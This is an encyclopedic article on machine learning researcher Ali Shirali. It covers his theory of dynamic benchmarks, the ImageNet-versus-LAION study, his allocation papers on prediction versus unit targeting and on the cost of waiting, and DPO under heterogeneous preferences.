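# Ali Shirali: career and research on benchmarks, allocation and human preferences

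## Education, career and research on benchmarks

Ali Shirali is a machine learning researcher who studies how to design, use and evaluate algorithms that deal with people. He trained as an electrical engineer at Sharif University in Tehran and did his doctoral work at the University of California, Berkeley, under Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt. His main papers are about the benchmarks researchers use to score their models, how to allocate scarce help, how to train one model for people who disagree, and what users must do to steer a system that misinterprets what they want.

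Shirali's homepage lists a bachelor's degree at Sharif from 2015 to 2019 and a master's there from 2019 to 2021. He had the highest grades in his bachelor's class. His master's thesis, in Persian, is about predicting which customers will leave a subscription service in response to its recommendations. *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022), which he wrote alone in his first year at Berkeley, deals with test data that recommender systems generate in sequence, so that the examples are not independent. In the summer of 2024 he interned at AppLovin, an advertising technology company, on its bidding and recommender systems. He later worked part-time with the property site Zillow on whether its published home-value estimates affect the housing market.

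In autumn 2024 he visited Harvard's group for economics and computer science to work with Abebe and Ariel Procaccia. Procaccia studies social choice, which is about how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The visit led to two papers, one on the drawbacks of waiting for better predictions before helping anyone and one on training a language model on the preferences of people who disagree. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), a paper by other researchers that cites the second of these, proves that fitting a model to human preferences is a social choice problem whenever people's utilities have a linear form.

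Around November 2025, Shirali wrote on his homepage that he expected to complete his PhD that December and was open to jobs in industry and academia. This is the latest dated information about his position. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of that year's Berkeley theses, has no entry for him, which is consistent with his having filed in 2025 as planned or not having filed yet. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists seven of his papers from 2023 to 2025 and none from 2026.

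Shirali sorts his research by three questions: what to optimize, how to decide, and how to tell whether the result works. His papers on preferences address the first question. His papers on allocation address the second, as does his work on a method for learning treatment policies in critical care from several objectives at once. His two papers on benchmarks, both with Hardt, address the third. He has also co-written papers less closely tied to these questions, including work on comparing representations in brains and in models, and on how triadic closure (the tendency of two people with a common friend to become friends) affects segregation in networks. Another, on collective counterfactual explanations, concerns the advice people get on what to change to obtain a different decision from a model, and what happens when many of them follow it.

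### A theory of dynamic benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of test examples, fixed or growing, on which researchers score and compare models. For a fixed benchmark, builders split the data, fit a model to one part and score it on the other. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark. Hardt's book also reports complaints that, under this pressure, researchers overfit to the test set over the years, models exploit quirks in the data, and good scores carry over poorly to the world outside.

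Dynamic benchmarks were one proposed solution. In each round, builders fit a model, annotators look for examples it gets wrong, and those examples are added to the data for the next round. The hope was for a benchmark that "gets harder as models improve", as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* puts it. By the time Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied the idea in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, several platforms were already running, and experiments had found that examples written to fool a model do not necessarily produce better or more robust models, though nobody had a theory of why.

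Their model starts from a target distribution D, which contains every example of interest, and assumes that some perfect classifier exists. The *risk* of a classifier is the share of examples it gets wrong. Builders are imperfect, but on any data they receive, they produce a classifier whose risk is within a fixed margin ε of the lowest possible. Annotators are ideal and can return the whole distribution of a classifier's errors. Each round has three steps.

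1. Builders fit a classifier to the current data.
2. Annotators return the part of D that this classifier gets wrong.
3. The organiser mixes the starting data with all the error sets found so far, and the mixture becomes the data for the next round.

A majority vote of the classifiers from all rounds decides each label. One round already reduces the risk to ε, but Shirali and colleagues argue for continuing because the remaining errors can be the ones that matter. They point out that a classifier with 95 percent accuracy does badly in use if the real cases cluster in the other 5 percent.

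With perfect builders (ε = 0), three rounds are enough for a majority vote to make no errors. Each classifier is correct on every example that earlier classifiers got wrong, so no two make the same mistake, and a vote of three is wrong only where at least two of them are.

A weaker version of this argument holds for imperfect builders. Suppose the starting data match the target. The first classifier errs on at most ε of D. Its errors make up half of the next round's data, so a classifier with risk ε on that data misclassifies at most a 2ε share of those errors. The two classifiers therefore share mistakes on at most 2ε² of D, or 0.02 percent when ε is 1 percent. The same reasoning bounds the overlap of the other pairs, so the risk of the three-way vote is of order ε². If the starting data differ from the target, the bound has an additional term, ε times a measure of the distance between the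 two, so a poor initial sample can cancel the improvement.

The guarantee stops improving after the third round. For any number of rounds and any weighting of the mixture or the votes, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the final risk is at least ε²/8. The cause is forgetting, which happens because each error set becomes a smaller share of the data as more are added, so a classifier can do poorly on an old set while its overall error stays within the allowed ε. With equal weights, it can get an entire early error set wrong again once the data has 1/ε parts.

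How much this matters depends on ε. When ε is 20 percent, the floor is one error in 200 examples. At 1 percent it is one in 80,000, which few test sets are large enough to detect. The upper and lower bounds also agree only up to a constant factor, so later rounds may still reduce the error within that factor. The lower bound is a worst-case result. It shows that a bad sequence of classifiers exists, but not how often builders would encounter one.

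Label noise makes things worse, and the mechanism here is more plausible. Annotators disagree, and some labels are close to random. No classifier can do well on those examples, so every model makes errors on them and annotators keep adding them to the benchmark. If 10 percent of the examples carry coin-flip labels and builders come within 1 percentage point of the best attainable risk, the noisy examples account for 5 points of error and the sound ones for at most 1. At least five sixths of the examples annotators add are then noisy, and after one round of equal mixing, noisy examples make up close to half of the data. The general theorem covers cases where the noisy share δ exceeds ε. For a number of rounds up to the order of δ/ε, noisy examples make up at least a constant share of the benchmark, and models fitted to it can do unexpectedly badly on everything else.

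A more elaborate, hierarchical design gets below the ε² barrier. An organiser runs a complete three-round benchmark and treats the majority vote of its classifiers as a single classifier. Annotators collect that classifier's errors, which go into the starting data for another three-round benchmark. After three such benchmarks, the organiser takes a majority vote of the three resulting classifiers.

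| Design | Rounds of annotation and fitting | Guaranteed risk | Floor in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fit to a static benchmark | 1 | order ε | – |
| Sequential dynamic benchmark | 3 | order ε² | ε²/8, however many rounds follow |
| Two-level hierarchy | 9 | order ε³ | ε³/2 |

The guarantees hold when the starting data are close to the target. The ε³/2 lower bound rules out ε⁴, the square of what the inner benchmark achieves. The nested design needs nine rounds instead of three. The rounds must run in sequence, because annotators working on separate copies of the benchmark could find much the same weaknesses. A third level would need 27 rounds, and Shirali and colleagues knew of no real dynamic benchmark that had gone beyond 20. They also look at an alternative related to boosting, in which the model grows more complex as new errors come in. Its risk goes to zero in theory,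 but in practice the method is too slow or cannot be computed.

The stalling theorem describes a worst case, so Shirali and colleagues used simulations to examine whether stalling is common. They used two standard datasets: CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. For each dataset, they trained a base classifier and discarded the examples it got wrong, which guaranteed that a perfect solution existed for the rest. They then alternated between fitting a new classifier and giving more weight to its mistakes, for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI. Runs differed only in the random elements of training. The risk of the majority vote levelled off above zero on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the spread between runs barely changed from round to round, and runs that started well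 or poorly stayed that way. The SNLI runs fluctuated more.

This is decent evidence that the floor matters in practice, with some limits. The models were small, and the "annotators" only reweighted examples already in the dataset, whereas people can invent new ones. The theory also holds ε fixed, which is reasonable for one generation of models on one kind of task. But if a benchmark is used for several years, much better methods will replace the old ones, and each change will lower ε and with it the floor. Assuming ideal annotators, by contrast, strengthens the result. As Shirali and colleagues point out, if a benchmark stalls even when people find every error, it should do no better when they miss some.

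This work dates from when the examples in a dynamic benchmark were used both to train the next model and to test it. Today's arguments are mostly about testing alone, and "dynamic" has gained another meaning. *Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, argues for synthetic tests that an evaluator generates fresh each time, because a model trained on much of the web may have memorised any fixed set. It cites evidence that scores on well-known tests such as MMLU and GSM8k drop sharply when someone reorders the answer options, rephrases the question or adds a distracting detail. Nothing accumulates from one round to the next in this scheme, so the stalling result does not apply to it.

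Researchers also continue to collect questions that models get wrong. Kelly and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that are easy for people but that some model had already got wrong. Those questions are used only to test models, so the theorem about rounds has little bearing on them. The point about noise is more relevant, because anyone who picks questions where a model's answer disagrees with the answer key will tend to pick up faulty keys as well, and needs a separate check that people can solve the remaining questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short questions on visual perception, argues as a matter of principle that a benchmark should establish what humans can solve independently of how models perform.

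### Why ImageNet looks unlike the web

Human checking introduces its own bias, however, which is the subject of Shirali's other benchmark paper. ImageNet was the central benchmark of computer vision for nearly a decade. Its makers ran image searches for each category, then paid annotators to keep the pictures that showed the right thing. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2024, first posted in 2023), Shirali and Hardt asked what the dataset would have been like if nobody had looked at the pictures.

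They started with LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images from the web and their captions. They kept the 21 million images whose caption contained a name of at least one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Some names have more than one meaning. For example, "puma" is a name for the cougar, but on the web it usually refers to the sportswear brand. So they also required the caption to be close in meaning to the category's dictionary definition, as measured by CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into comparable vectors. They dropped images that fitted several categories, images that LAION had tagged as unsafe, and images with the category's name written in them. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 categories.

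Classifiers trained on ImageNet do markedly worse on it. Across four families of models, accuracy falls by 5 to 12 percentage points when every category counts equally, and by another 5 to 10 when common categories count for more. The drop was 10 to 15 points with a different text model for the caption matching, and 7 to 10 with only the 50 best-matching images per category, so it does not depend on one filtering choice.

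As evidence that LAIONet is not simply harder than ImageNet or full of mislabelled pictures, Shirali and Hardt report that CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels, scores within 2 percent on the two datasets. They acknowledge that this test may favour LAIONet, because CLIP learned its text and image vectors together and its text vectors had already been used to help choose LAIONet's images. They also found that in almost two thirds of the categories, LAIONet's images were significantly less similar to one another than ImageNet's. The classifiers' accuracy fell most in the categories where this difference was largest.

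In Shirali and Hardt's causal explanation, a category gives rise to both images and captions. If a collector selects by caption alone, then among images with the same caption, selection is independent of what the picture looks like. A caption such as "our dog at the beach" doesn't specify the angle, the light, the breed or whether the dog is half hidden behind a towel, so the selected images can vary in all these ways. Shirali and Hardt call the caption an information bottleneck because it contains so little information about the picture that selecting on it can distort the range of pictures only slightly. An annotator who sees the picture can select on anything in it. If annotators prefer clear, typical dogs, the dataset ends up with those, and a classifier's high score on it overstates how well the classifier recognizes dogs in more varied images.

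Three further experiments test whether the picture itself influenced which images were selected for ImageNet. The most direct uses ImageNetV2, a later recreation of the test set with three versions, in which an average of 73, 85 or 93 percent of annotators accepted each image. If selecting images by looking at them makes a dataset less varied, stricter agreement should reduce variety further. Variety did fall as agreement rose. The 73 percent version is about as varied as LAIONet, while the 93 percent version comes closest to the original ImageNet.

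Another experiment uses the original Flickr captions, which other researchers had recovered for about a third of ImageNet. Most of these captions match their image's category well, but a substantial minority do not. For those captions, at least 5 percent of the other categories were on average a better match than the image's own. It is hard to see how text alone could have placed those images in their categories. Shirali and Hardt also found the most similar LAION caption to each recovered caption and built a dataset from the corresponding images. If text alone had determined ImageNet's contents, this dataset should have resembled ImageNet, but its images were significantly more varied in almost 70 percent of categories.

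The caption-matching experiment is the weakest of these because it compares Flickr with the web at large, and people may post different pictures under the same words in the two places, regardless of what annotators did. Shirali and Hardt also mention that the recovered captions may be incomplete and that many had no close match in LAION. They don't claim to know which step made selection depend on the image, since the search engine may have ranked results by visual features before any annotator saw them. The ImageNetV2 comparison avoids most of these problems because it keeps the source of the images roughly constant and varies how strict the annotators were.

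They advise dataset builders who want variety to choose candidates by a short description, without using the full example. A drawback of this method is that it can exclude whole categories. In LAIONet, requiring a close match between caption and definition left 85 of the 1,000 categories with no images.

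## When prediction helps to allocate scarce help

In his papers on allocation, Shirali again compares coarse selection with case-by-case selection. Here a planner, the public body or organisation that decides who receives a scarce resource, is selecting people. Schools, housing agencies and hospitals use risk scores to choose who gets tutoring, rent assistance or extra care, assuming that better predictions reduce waste. Shirali and his co-authors examined two reasons to doubt this. Predictions cost money that could have helped someone, and they take time, during which some people come to harm.

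### Individuals or whole units

In *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) divide a population into units of equal size, such as schools or neighbourhoods. Each person has a welfare between 0 and 1. Helping someone costs a fixed amount and raises their welfare by δ, up to a maximum of 1, so well-off people, defined here as those who start above 1 − δ, gain less than δ.

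The planner has a budget B and two ways to spend it. With individual targeting, the planner pays a price p for predictions of everyone's welfare, then helps the people with the lowest predicted welfare. With unit targeting, the planner funds units in order, starting with the one that has the smallest share of well-off members, and staff in each unit hand out the help. Shirali and colleagues give prediction an advantage by assuming that the predictions are perfect.

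A simple case explains the role of inequality. Suppose staff help everyone in a chosen unit. A share ρ̄ of the whole population is well-off, and the shares in the individual units run evenly from ρ̄(1 − g) to ρ̄(1 + g), so g measures inequality between units. Let C be the cost of helping everyone. Individual targeting loses p/B of the budget to prediction. Unit targeting loses at most what it spends on well-off people, which is a fraction ρ̄(1 − g(1 − B/C)) of the budget. Units are therefore at least as good whenever

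p/B ≥ ρ̄(1 − g(1 − B/C)).

Suppose 30 percent of people are well-off and the budget can reach a quarter of the population. With strong inequality (g = 0.8), allocating by unit is sure to do at least as well as using prediction once prediction takes 12 percent of the budget. With weak inequality (g = 0.2), the threshold is 25.5 percent. A small budget favours allocating by unit because the planner can stop after the neediest units, and because a fixed price of prediction takes a larger share of the money.

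The main theorem covers any distribution of units. It also lets staff skip the best-off fraction q of their members, with mistakes amounting to at most a fraction q′ of the unit. In a school of 100 with q = 0.25 and q′ = 0.1, for example, 75 students get help, and at most 10 of them belong to the best-off 25. Inequality is the Gini index of the units' well-off shares, divided by its largest possible value, 1 − ρ̄, to give a number Ĝ between 0 and 1. As long as the budget covers no more than a fraction 1 − ρ̄ of the units, unit targeting is sure to win in either of these situations:

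- Inequality is high, meaning that Ĝ exceeds 1 − ¼(q/ρ̄)(1 − ρ̄)/(1 − q), and the budget covers at most (1 − ρ̄)/2 of the units. Unit targeting then achieves all but a fraction q′/(1 − q) of the best possible result, and it wins if prediction costs more than that fraction of the budget. A lower threshold for Ĝ is enough when the budget meets a further limit.
- Prediction costs more than a fraction ρ̄(1 − Ĝ)/(1 − ρ̄Ĝ) of the budget. This is enough at any level of inequality, and the fraction shrinks as inequality grows.

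Versions of the abstract differ on the conditions prediction must meet to outperform. In the conference proceedings, Shirali and colleagues write that inequality must be low "and" the budget high, while another version has "or". A second theorem, on when individual targeting can be guaranteed to outperform, supports "and" for most budgets. Prediction must cost no more than ρ̄(1 − Ĝ) of the budget, so the budget must be large relative to the price of prediction however equal the units are. Inequality must also be low unless the budget covers more than (1 − ρ̄)/2 of the units or prediction is nearly free, and "or" is accurate only in those cases. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a planner with a large budget and fairly equal units still has no guarantee that prediction is worth buying.

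Shirali and colleagues illustrate the result with census data on school districts, using household income as a stand-in for welfare. They assume that prediction takes 20 percent of the budget, that the planner can treat half of the districts, and that staff can skip the best-off 30 percent almost without error. Unit targeting does better in eight districts around Los Angeles and eight in New York State. Individual targeting does better in six Utah districts, where the Gini index is about a quarter of New York's. These worked examples use real income distributions, but nobody ran a programme in these districts, and a much cheaper predictor could change the result.

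Similar results hold when the benefit of help varies smoothly with a person's welfare. The basic model treats unit averages as free, but a planner can estimate them from a small sample of people in each unit. The cost of sampling becomes negligible when there are many units and the budget reaches enough of them.

### Who pays for targeting inside a unit

The assumption about staff is harder to defend. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) object that skipping the best-off members is itself individual targeting, which the model treats as free when units do it but as a cost everywhere else. Shirali and colleagues do have some evidence that schools can do it. They cite a trial of an early-warning system for dropout that found no significant effect. The trial's authors attributed this to the comparison schools already doing much the same on their own.

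These results depend heavily on this assumption, however. If staff cannot skip anyone (q = 0), the threshold for high inequality becomes 1, which Ĝ cannot exceed, so high inequality can no longer guarantee that unit-level allocation does better. Unit-level allocation is still guaranteed to do better if prediction is expensive enough. For example, when half the population is well-off and Ĝ is 0.5, the guarantee holds only if prediction takes more than a third of the budget.

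Jacobsen and Kohli rebuilt the model without free targeting inside units. Their planner pays to measure people's welfare one at a time, and unit targeting needs only a sample from each unit. Let λ be the cost of measuring one person divided by the cost of helping one, k/P the share of the population the budget could help, and G the Gini index before rescaling. In large populations, units have the better worst-case guarantee when

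λ > (k/P) · ρ̄(1 − G)/(1 − ρ̄(1 − G)).

If the budget covers a quarter of the population, half the population is well-off and G = 0.2, individual targeting does better only if measuring a person costs less than about 17 percent of what helping one costs. At G = 0.4, the figure is 11 percent. So the original conclusion about inequality still holds, but in a weaker form that depends on the costs of measuring and helping people. Jacobsen and Kohli also find that targeting units becomes more favorable when individual outcomes are hard to predict, because the unpredictable part averages out over many people. They were mainly interested in differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an allocation can reveal about any one person. The loss it causes becomes negligible in large populations, so it has little effect on the choice between targeting individuals and units.

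A more direct challenge comes from eviction prevention in St. Louis, where outreach workers go door to door telling tenants what help is available. In *Who Pays the RENT?*, Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025) compared visiting every property in the worst neighbourhoods with visiting only the properties a model had marked as high-risk. They counted the cost of each visit and of travel between neighbourhoods. In almost every scenario, individual targeting reached more of the households that landlords then tried to evict. The exception was St. Louis County with a low budget, very expensive travel and a rule that workers must visit the riskiest properties first. With a budget for three county neighbourhoods, and assuming that visits cut the chance of eviction by 30 percent, individual targeting prevented an expected 67 evictions, compared with 12 for visiting whole neighbourhoods.

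The St. Louis data can be consistent with the theorem, even though St. Louis is one of the most segregated cities in the United States. Mashiat and colleagues reversed both of the assumptions that had favoured units. Their neighbourhood teams knock on every door, and their risk scores cost nothing. High-risk properties are also rare, at 8.5 percent of the total, and spread over many neighbourhoods. Even in a bad neighbourhood, most properties don't need a visit, so a city that people ordinarily call segregated can have low inequality in the theorem's sense. A planner has to check the costs and the spread of need before relying on either the theorem or the St. Louis data.

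### The cost of waiting

Waiting for predictions to become accurate can do harm even when the predictions are free. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) considers people who each have a fixed probability p of failing between one time step and the next, such as by dropping out of school or losing a home. At every step, the planner receives a yes-or-no warning signal about each person still in the group, with more warnings for people with a higher p. The best available ranking orders people by their number of warnings so far.

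Each new signal improves the planner's estimates, but the people at highest risk are also the first to leave. Suppose half of a group has a failure probability of p = 0.5 at each step and the other half has p = 0.1. After one step, 50 percent of the first half and 90 percent of the second remain, so the high-risk share falls from 50 percent to about 36 percent (0.25 out of 0.70). After another step it is 24 percent. In general, this change-in-population effect multiplies the share of people with failure probability p by (1 − p)/(1 − μ) at each step, where μ is the current average failure probability.

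Whether a planner should wait depends on the budget. Take 1,000 such people and let the chance of a warning equal p. After the first signal, 300 people have given a warning, 250 of them high-risk. A planner who can help 50 people and acts now will reach about 42 high-risk people. Waiting one step and choosing among those with two warnings raises that to about 47. With a budget for 300 people, acting now reaches 250 high-risk people, while waiting reaches only about 191 because half of the high-risk group has already failed.

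The ranking theorem describes the same tension for the group as a whole. Ranking risk is the chance that the planner puts two randomly chosen remaining people in the wrong order. Shirali and colleagues prove, using some approximations, that it can improve from step t to the next only if

Var(p)/(1 − E(p))² − O(1/√t) < C/t.

Here E(p) and Var(p) are the mean and variance of p among the people still in the group, and C is a constant. The left side is the damage from losing people who were easy to identify. It grows with inequality, which in this paper means the variance of risk between individuals. The right side is the gain from one more observation, which shrinks as observations accumulate. The ranking can therefore get worse even though every individual prediction improves.

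Shirali and colleagues conclude that the condition becomes harder to meet over time. This need not be true, because the variance can fall as high-risk people leave. In the example above, the first term on the left drops from 0.082 to 0.064 after one step.

#### When to spend the budget

For a planner who must spend everything at once, the paper has a bound on how long waiting can be worthwhile. It assumes that help is fully effective, so anyone who receives it never fails. The benefit of helping someone at step t is then the chance that they would otherwise have failed by the final step T, which is 1 − (1 − p)^(T − t). With N people and a budget for B of them, total benefit can increase after step t only if t is below

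t* = T/2 + (1 + G/4 + (γ + 1/γ)/4) · ((γ + 1) ln(N/B) + 1).

G now limits how quickly the number of people declines as p rises. G is zero when all values of p are equally common, which is the most unequal case under this definition. γ, which is greater than 1, describes how readily people give warnings before they fail. More inequality or a larger budget lowers the bound, which favours acting earlier.

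Shirali and colleagues take this to mean that a planner rarely needs to wait past the halfway point, but the bound can fall well after it. With T = 40, a budget for one person in ten, G = 0 and γ close to 1, the bound is about 28. With T = 10 and everything else unchanged, it is about 13, which is later than the final step and therefore rules out nothing. Under these settings the bound is informative only when there are at least 17 steps, more than a school programme that makes one decision a year will ever have. The bound is only an upper limit, so the best time may be much earlier. A more general theorem, which covers treatments that are less than fully effective, supports a similar conclusion.

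A small budget has opposite effects in the two papers. In the first, it is a reason not to buy predictions, because their fixed price would take too much of it. In the second, it is a reason to wait for better predictions, because a planner who can help only a few people can accept losing some in exchange for being surer about the rest.

Many planners can spread their spending over several steps. The number of possible schedules is enormous, but in a large population the best one has a simple form. At each step, the planner helps everyone whose count of warnings has reached a cutoff, and the cutoff stays the same or rises by one from one step to the next. The one possible exception is a step at which the planner helps only some of the people exactly at the cutoff, after which the cutoff rises by one or two. An algorithm can therefore search the possible cutoffs for T steps in about T³ · 2^T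 operations, whatever the population or budget. That is roughly 130,000 operations for 8 steps but 7 × 10¹⁶ for 40, so the method suits the short programmes for which the bound is often uninformative.

Shirali and colleagues tested the algorithm on a population modelled on the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, which followed US school students and recorded who dropped out. They fitted a distribution of risk, averaging about 7 percent, to the early dropout figures. They then compared budgets for 5, 10 and 20 percent of students. Larger budgets shifted the best allocation towards earlier steps. More unequal distributions of risk had the same effect in separate runs with the budget fixed at 10 percent.

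Only the distribution of risk comes from real students. The warning signals are simulated, and the model assumes that each student's risk stays constant and that help always works. The last assumption is strong for schools, since Shirali's earlier allocation paper cites two trials of early-warning programmes with no statistically significant effect. The theorem on one-time allocation also doesn't cover the fitted distribution, because it requires that higher risks never be more common than lower ones. Most students have a risk close to zero, but the curve rises again towards one. The simulation is evidence that the trade-off can matter at realistic dropout rates, but a school cannot use it to decide when to act. Shirali and colleagues say that their results "do not endorse early or late allocations for any specific setting", and that each policy problem needs its own empirical study.

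### Better predictions or more help

Both papers assume a fixed budget, but a planner could also spend money on enlarging the programme. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), by Juan Carlos Perdomo, gives a framework for comparing better prediction with other ways to raise welfare. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo apply it to programmes that screen people to find those in greatest need. Their prediction-access ratio divides the gain from screening slightly more people by the gain from predicting slightly better. Each gain is the increase in the share of the worst-off who are found.

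In a simple statistical model, the ratio is at least 1 when the predictor explains 15 to 85 percent of the variation in outcomes, the target group is 3 to 50 percent of the population, and the programme has no more places than there are people in that group. Better prediction matters most when the planner knows almost nothing, or when predictions are nearly perfect and the number of places matches the need. A percentage point of capacity and a percentage point of explained variation can have very different prices, so a ratio above 1 isn't enough to decide between them. The planner should add places if their cost, relative to the cost of better prediction, is below the ratio.

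Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model explained 15 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. Screening the 10 percent with the longest predicted unemployment found 28 percent of those who were out of work for more than a year, and screening 25 percent found 56 percent. A decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper did only 1 to 8 percent worse than the full model, and an employment office could make up the difference by screening more people.

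In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to any pair of investments, including larger payments to each recipient. They also provide software that lets planners run it on their own data. They discuss Shirali's theorem alongside the St. Louis study and a study of Wisconsin schools, where early-warning systems could achieve much of their benefit without predicting individual risk. In their view, no general theory can fully establish in advance which investment matters most, because this depends on a programme's current capacity, data and constraints.

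A planner may also need less accuracy than predictors are usually designed to achieve. Hardt and Casacuberta (2026), in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, cite Shirali's paper among those that question whether allocation has to start with individual prediction. They consider M groups that benefit from help to different degrees. Estimating every group's benefit to within an error ε takes on the order of M/ε² samples, but choosing groups whose total benefit is within a fraction ε of the best possible takes only about M/ε. For ε = 0.1, that is a tenth as many samples, up to constant factors.

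The saving comes from tolerating errors of about √ε in each estimate. Such errors can misplace only groups near the cutoff for receiving help. If benefits are spread smoothly, few groups are that close, and swapping two of them barely reduces the total benefit because their individual benefits are nearly equal. The argument fails when many groups are close to the cutoff. A planner with a flexible budget can then change it to move the cutoff. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* reports that, in experiments with data from randomised trials, changing the budget by at most two units was enough.

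## Training one model for people who disagree

The allocation papers assume an agreed measure of success, such as welfare or staying in school. Developers who train a language model on human judgments often have no such measure, because people want different things from the model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) examines what objective a single model should have in that case, and whether the usual training data are enough to achieve it. The paper grew out of Shirali's visit to Harvard and appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and at the NeurIPS conference that December.

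### Training from comparisons

Developers usually collect comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. To turn these choices into numbers, they assume that each response has a *reward*, a number for how good it is for a given person, and that people choose more predictably when the rewards are further apart. The most common version is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response y₂ to response y₁ is

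P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = σ(r(y₂) − r(y₁)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If they differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73 percent chance, and if they differ by 4, it has a 98 percent chance.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model r to the comparisons and then adjust the language model to earn high rewards. The result is a *policy* π, which gives each possible response y a probability π(y). Developers also penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model, π_ref, and a parameter β sets the strength of the penalty. Under the best policy, π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

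Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula in reverse to avoid training a reward model. If a policy is the best one for a reward, then β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals that reward, up to a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

Both methods assume that one reward function fits everybody, so they treat disagreement between annotators as random noise. Shirali and colleagues instead divide people into *user types*, each with its own reward function, and assume that each type's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. In general, no single Bradley-Terry model fits a mixture of types, so training on everyone's choices produces a compromise between the types.

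### The case for the average reward

In one of the paper's examples, three equally common types of people judge short, medium and long summaries. Type A strongly favours long ones, type B short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones.

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward | Preferred to a random rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4/3 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.3% |
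| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4/3 | 49.8% |

Comparisons depend only on differences in reward. If someone added 10 to all of type A's rewards, type A would make the same choices. A rule for combining the types should therefore give the same answer no matter what constant is added to each type's rewards.

The max-min rule, which picks the response whose least satisfied type has the highest reward, fails this test. With the rewards in the table, it picks medium, whose lowest reward is 1. After 10 is added to the rewards of types A and C, type B has the lowest reward for every summary, so the rule picks short. Averaging the rewards passes the test because the added constants raise all three averages by the same amount.

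Shirali and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a rule scores each response using only the types' rewards for that response. Under weak conditions such as continuity, the rule passes the test only if its score is a weighted sum of those rewards plus a constant. This excludes max-min and also Nash welfare, which multiplies the rewards. The proof doesn't determine the weights, but Shirali and colleagues count everyone equally because they think giving some people more weight needs a strong justification.

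The theorem's limit to rewards "for that response" matters because a rule that also considers how each type rates the other responses can make the constants cancel. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram et al., 2026) uses such a rule, which minimises the largest *regret* of any type. A type's regret is its loss compared with the best outcome it could have had. Adding a constant to a type's rewards changes the rewards for both outcomes equally, so the regret stays the same. A developer who cares most about the worst-served type can therefore still pursue that aim, and the theorem is weaker support for averaging than it first appears.

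### DPO follows the Borda count

With unlimited data, DPO ranks responses by their *Borda count* rather than maximising the average reward. A response's Borda count is how often people prefer it to an alternative drawn at random, and its rank reflects how far training raises or lowers its probability relative to π_ref. Shirali and colleagues adapted this result from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, who showed in 2023 that RLHF follows the same rule. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the much older mathematics behind it to Ernst Zermelo. The voting rule is named after the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that developers end up using the rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

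In the summaries example, the medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Types A and C each prefer it to the short one by 1 point and choose it 73 percent of the time. Type B prefers the short one by 3 points and chooses the medium one 5 percent of the time. Across the three types, the medium summary is chosen over the short one 50.3 percent of the time on average. Type B's preference is three times as strong as either of the others, but the probability of a choice can't exceed 100 percent, so it shifts the average less than the two weaker preferences do together.

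The margin is tiny and barely affects the DPO policy. If π_ref makes all three lengths equally likely and β is 0.1, DPO produces medium summaries about 36 percent of the time, while the policy that maximizes average reward produces them less than 2 percent of the time. In this case, DPO's main failure is that it hardly responds to strong preferences.

A minority can lose badly for the same reason. In another of the paper's examples, 90 percent of people prefer the second of two responses by half a point, and the other 10 percent find it offensive and rate it 10.5 points lower than the first. The first response has the higher average reward, but 56 percent of choices go to the second, so DPO ranks the second higher. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring compromises that no group strongly objects to. That fits the summaries, but this example shows that the rule doesn't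 guarantee such a compromise.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives annotators see. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two types and three responses in which raising the third response's share of the sample from 2 to 4 percent reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. More data does not help, because the reversal is due to the mix of responses, not chance. Language models make this problem more likely because they produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that standard reward learning is sensitive to such near-copies, and that giving crowded groups of similar responses less weight removes the sensitivity. This weighting requires first defining how similar two responses are.

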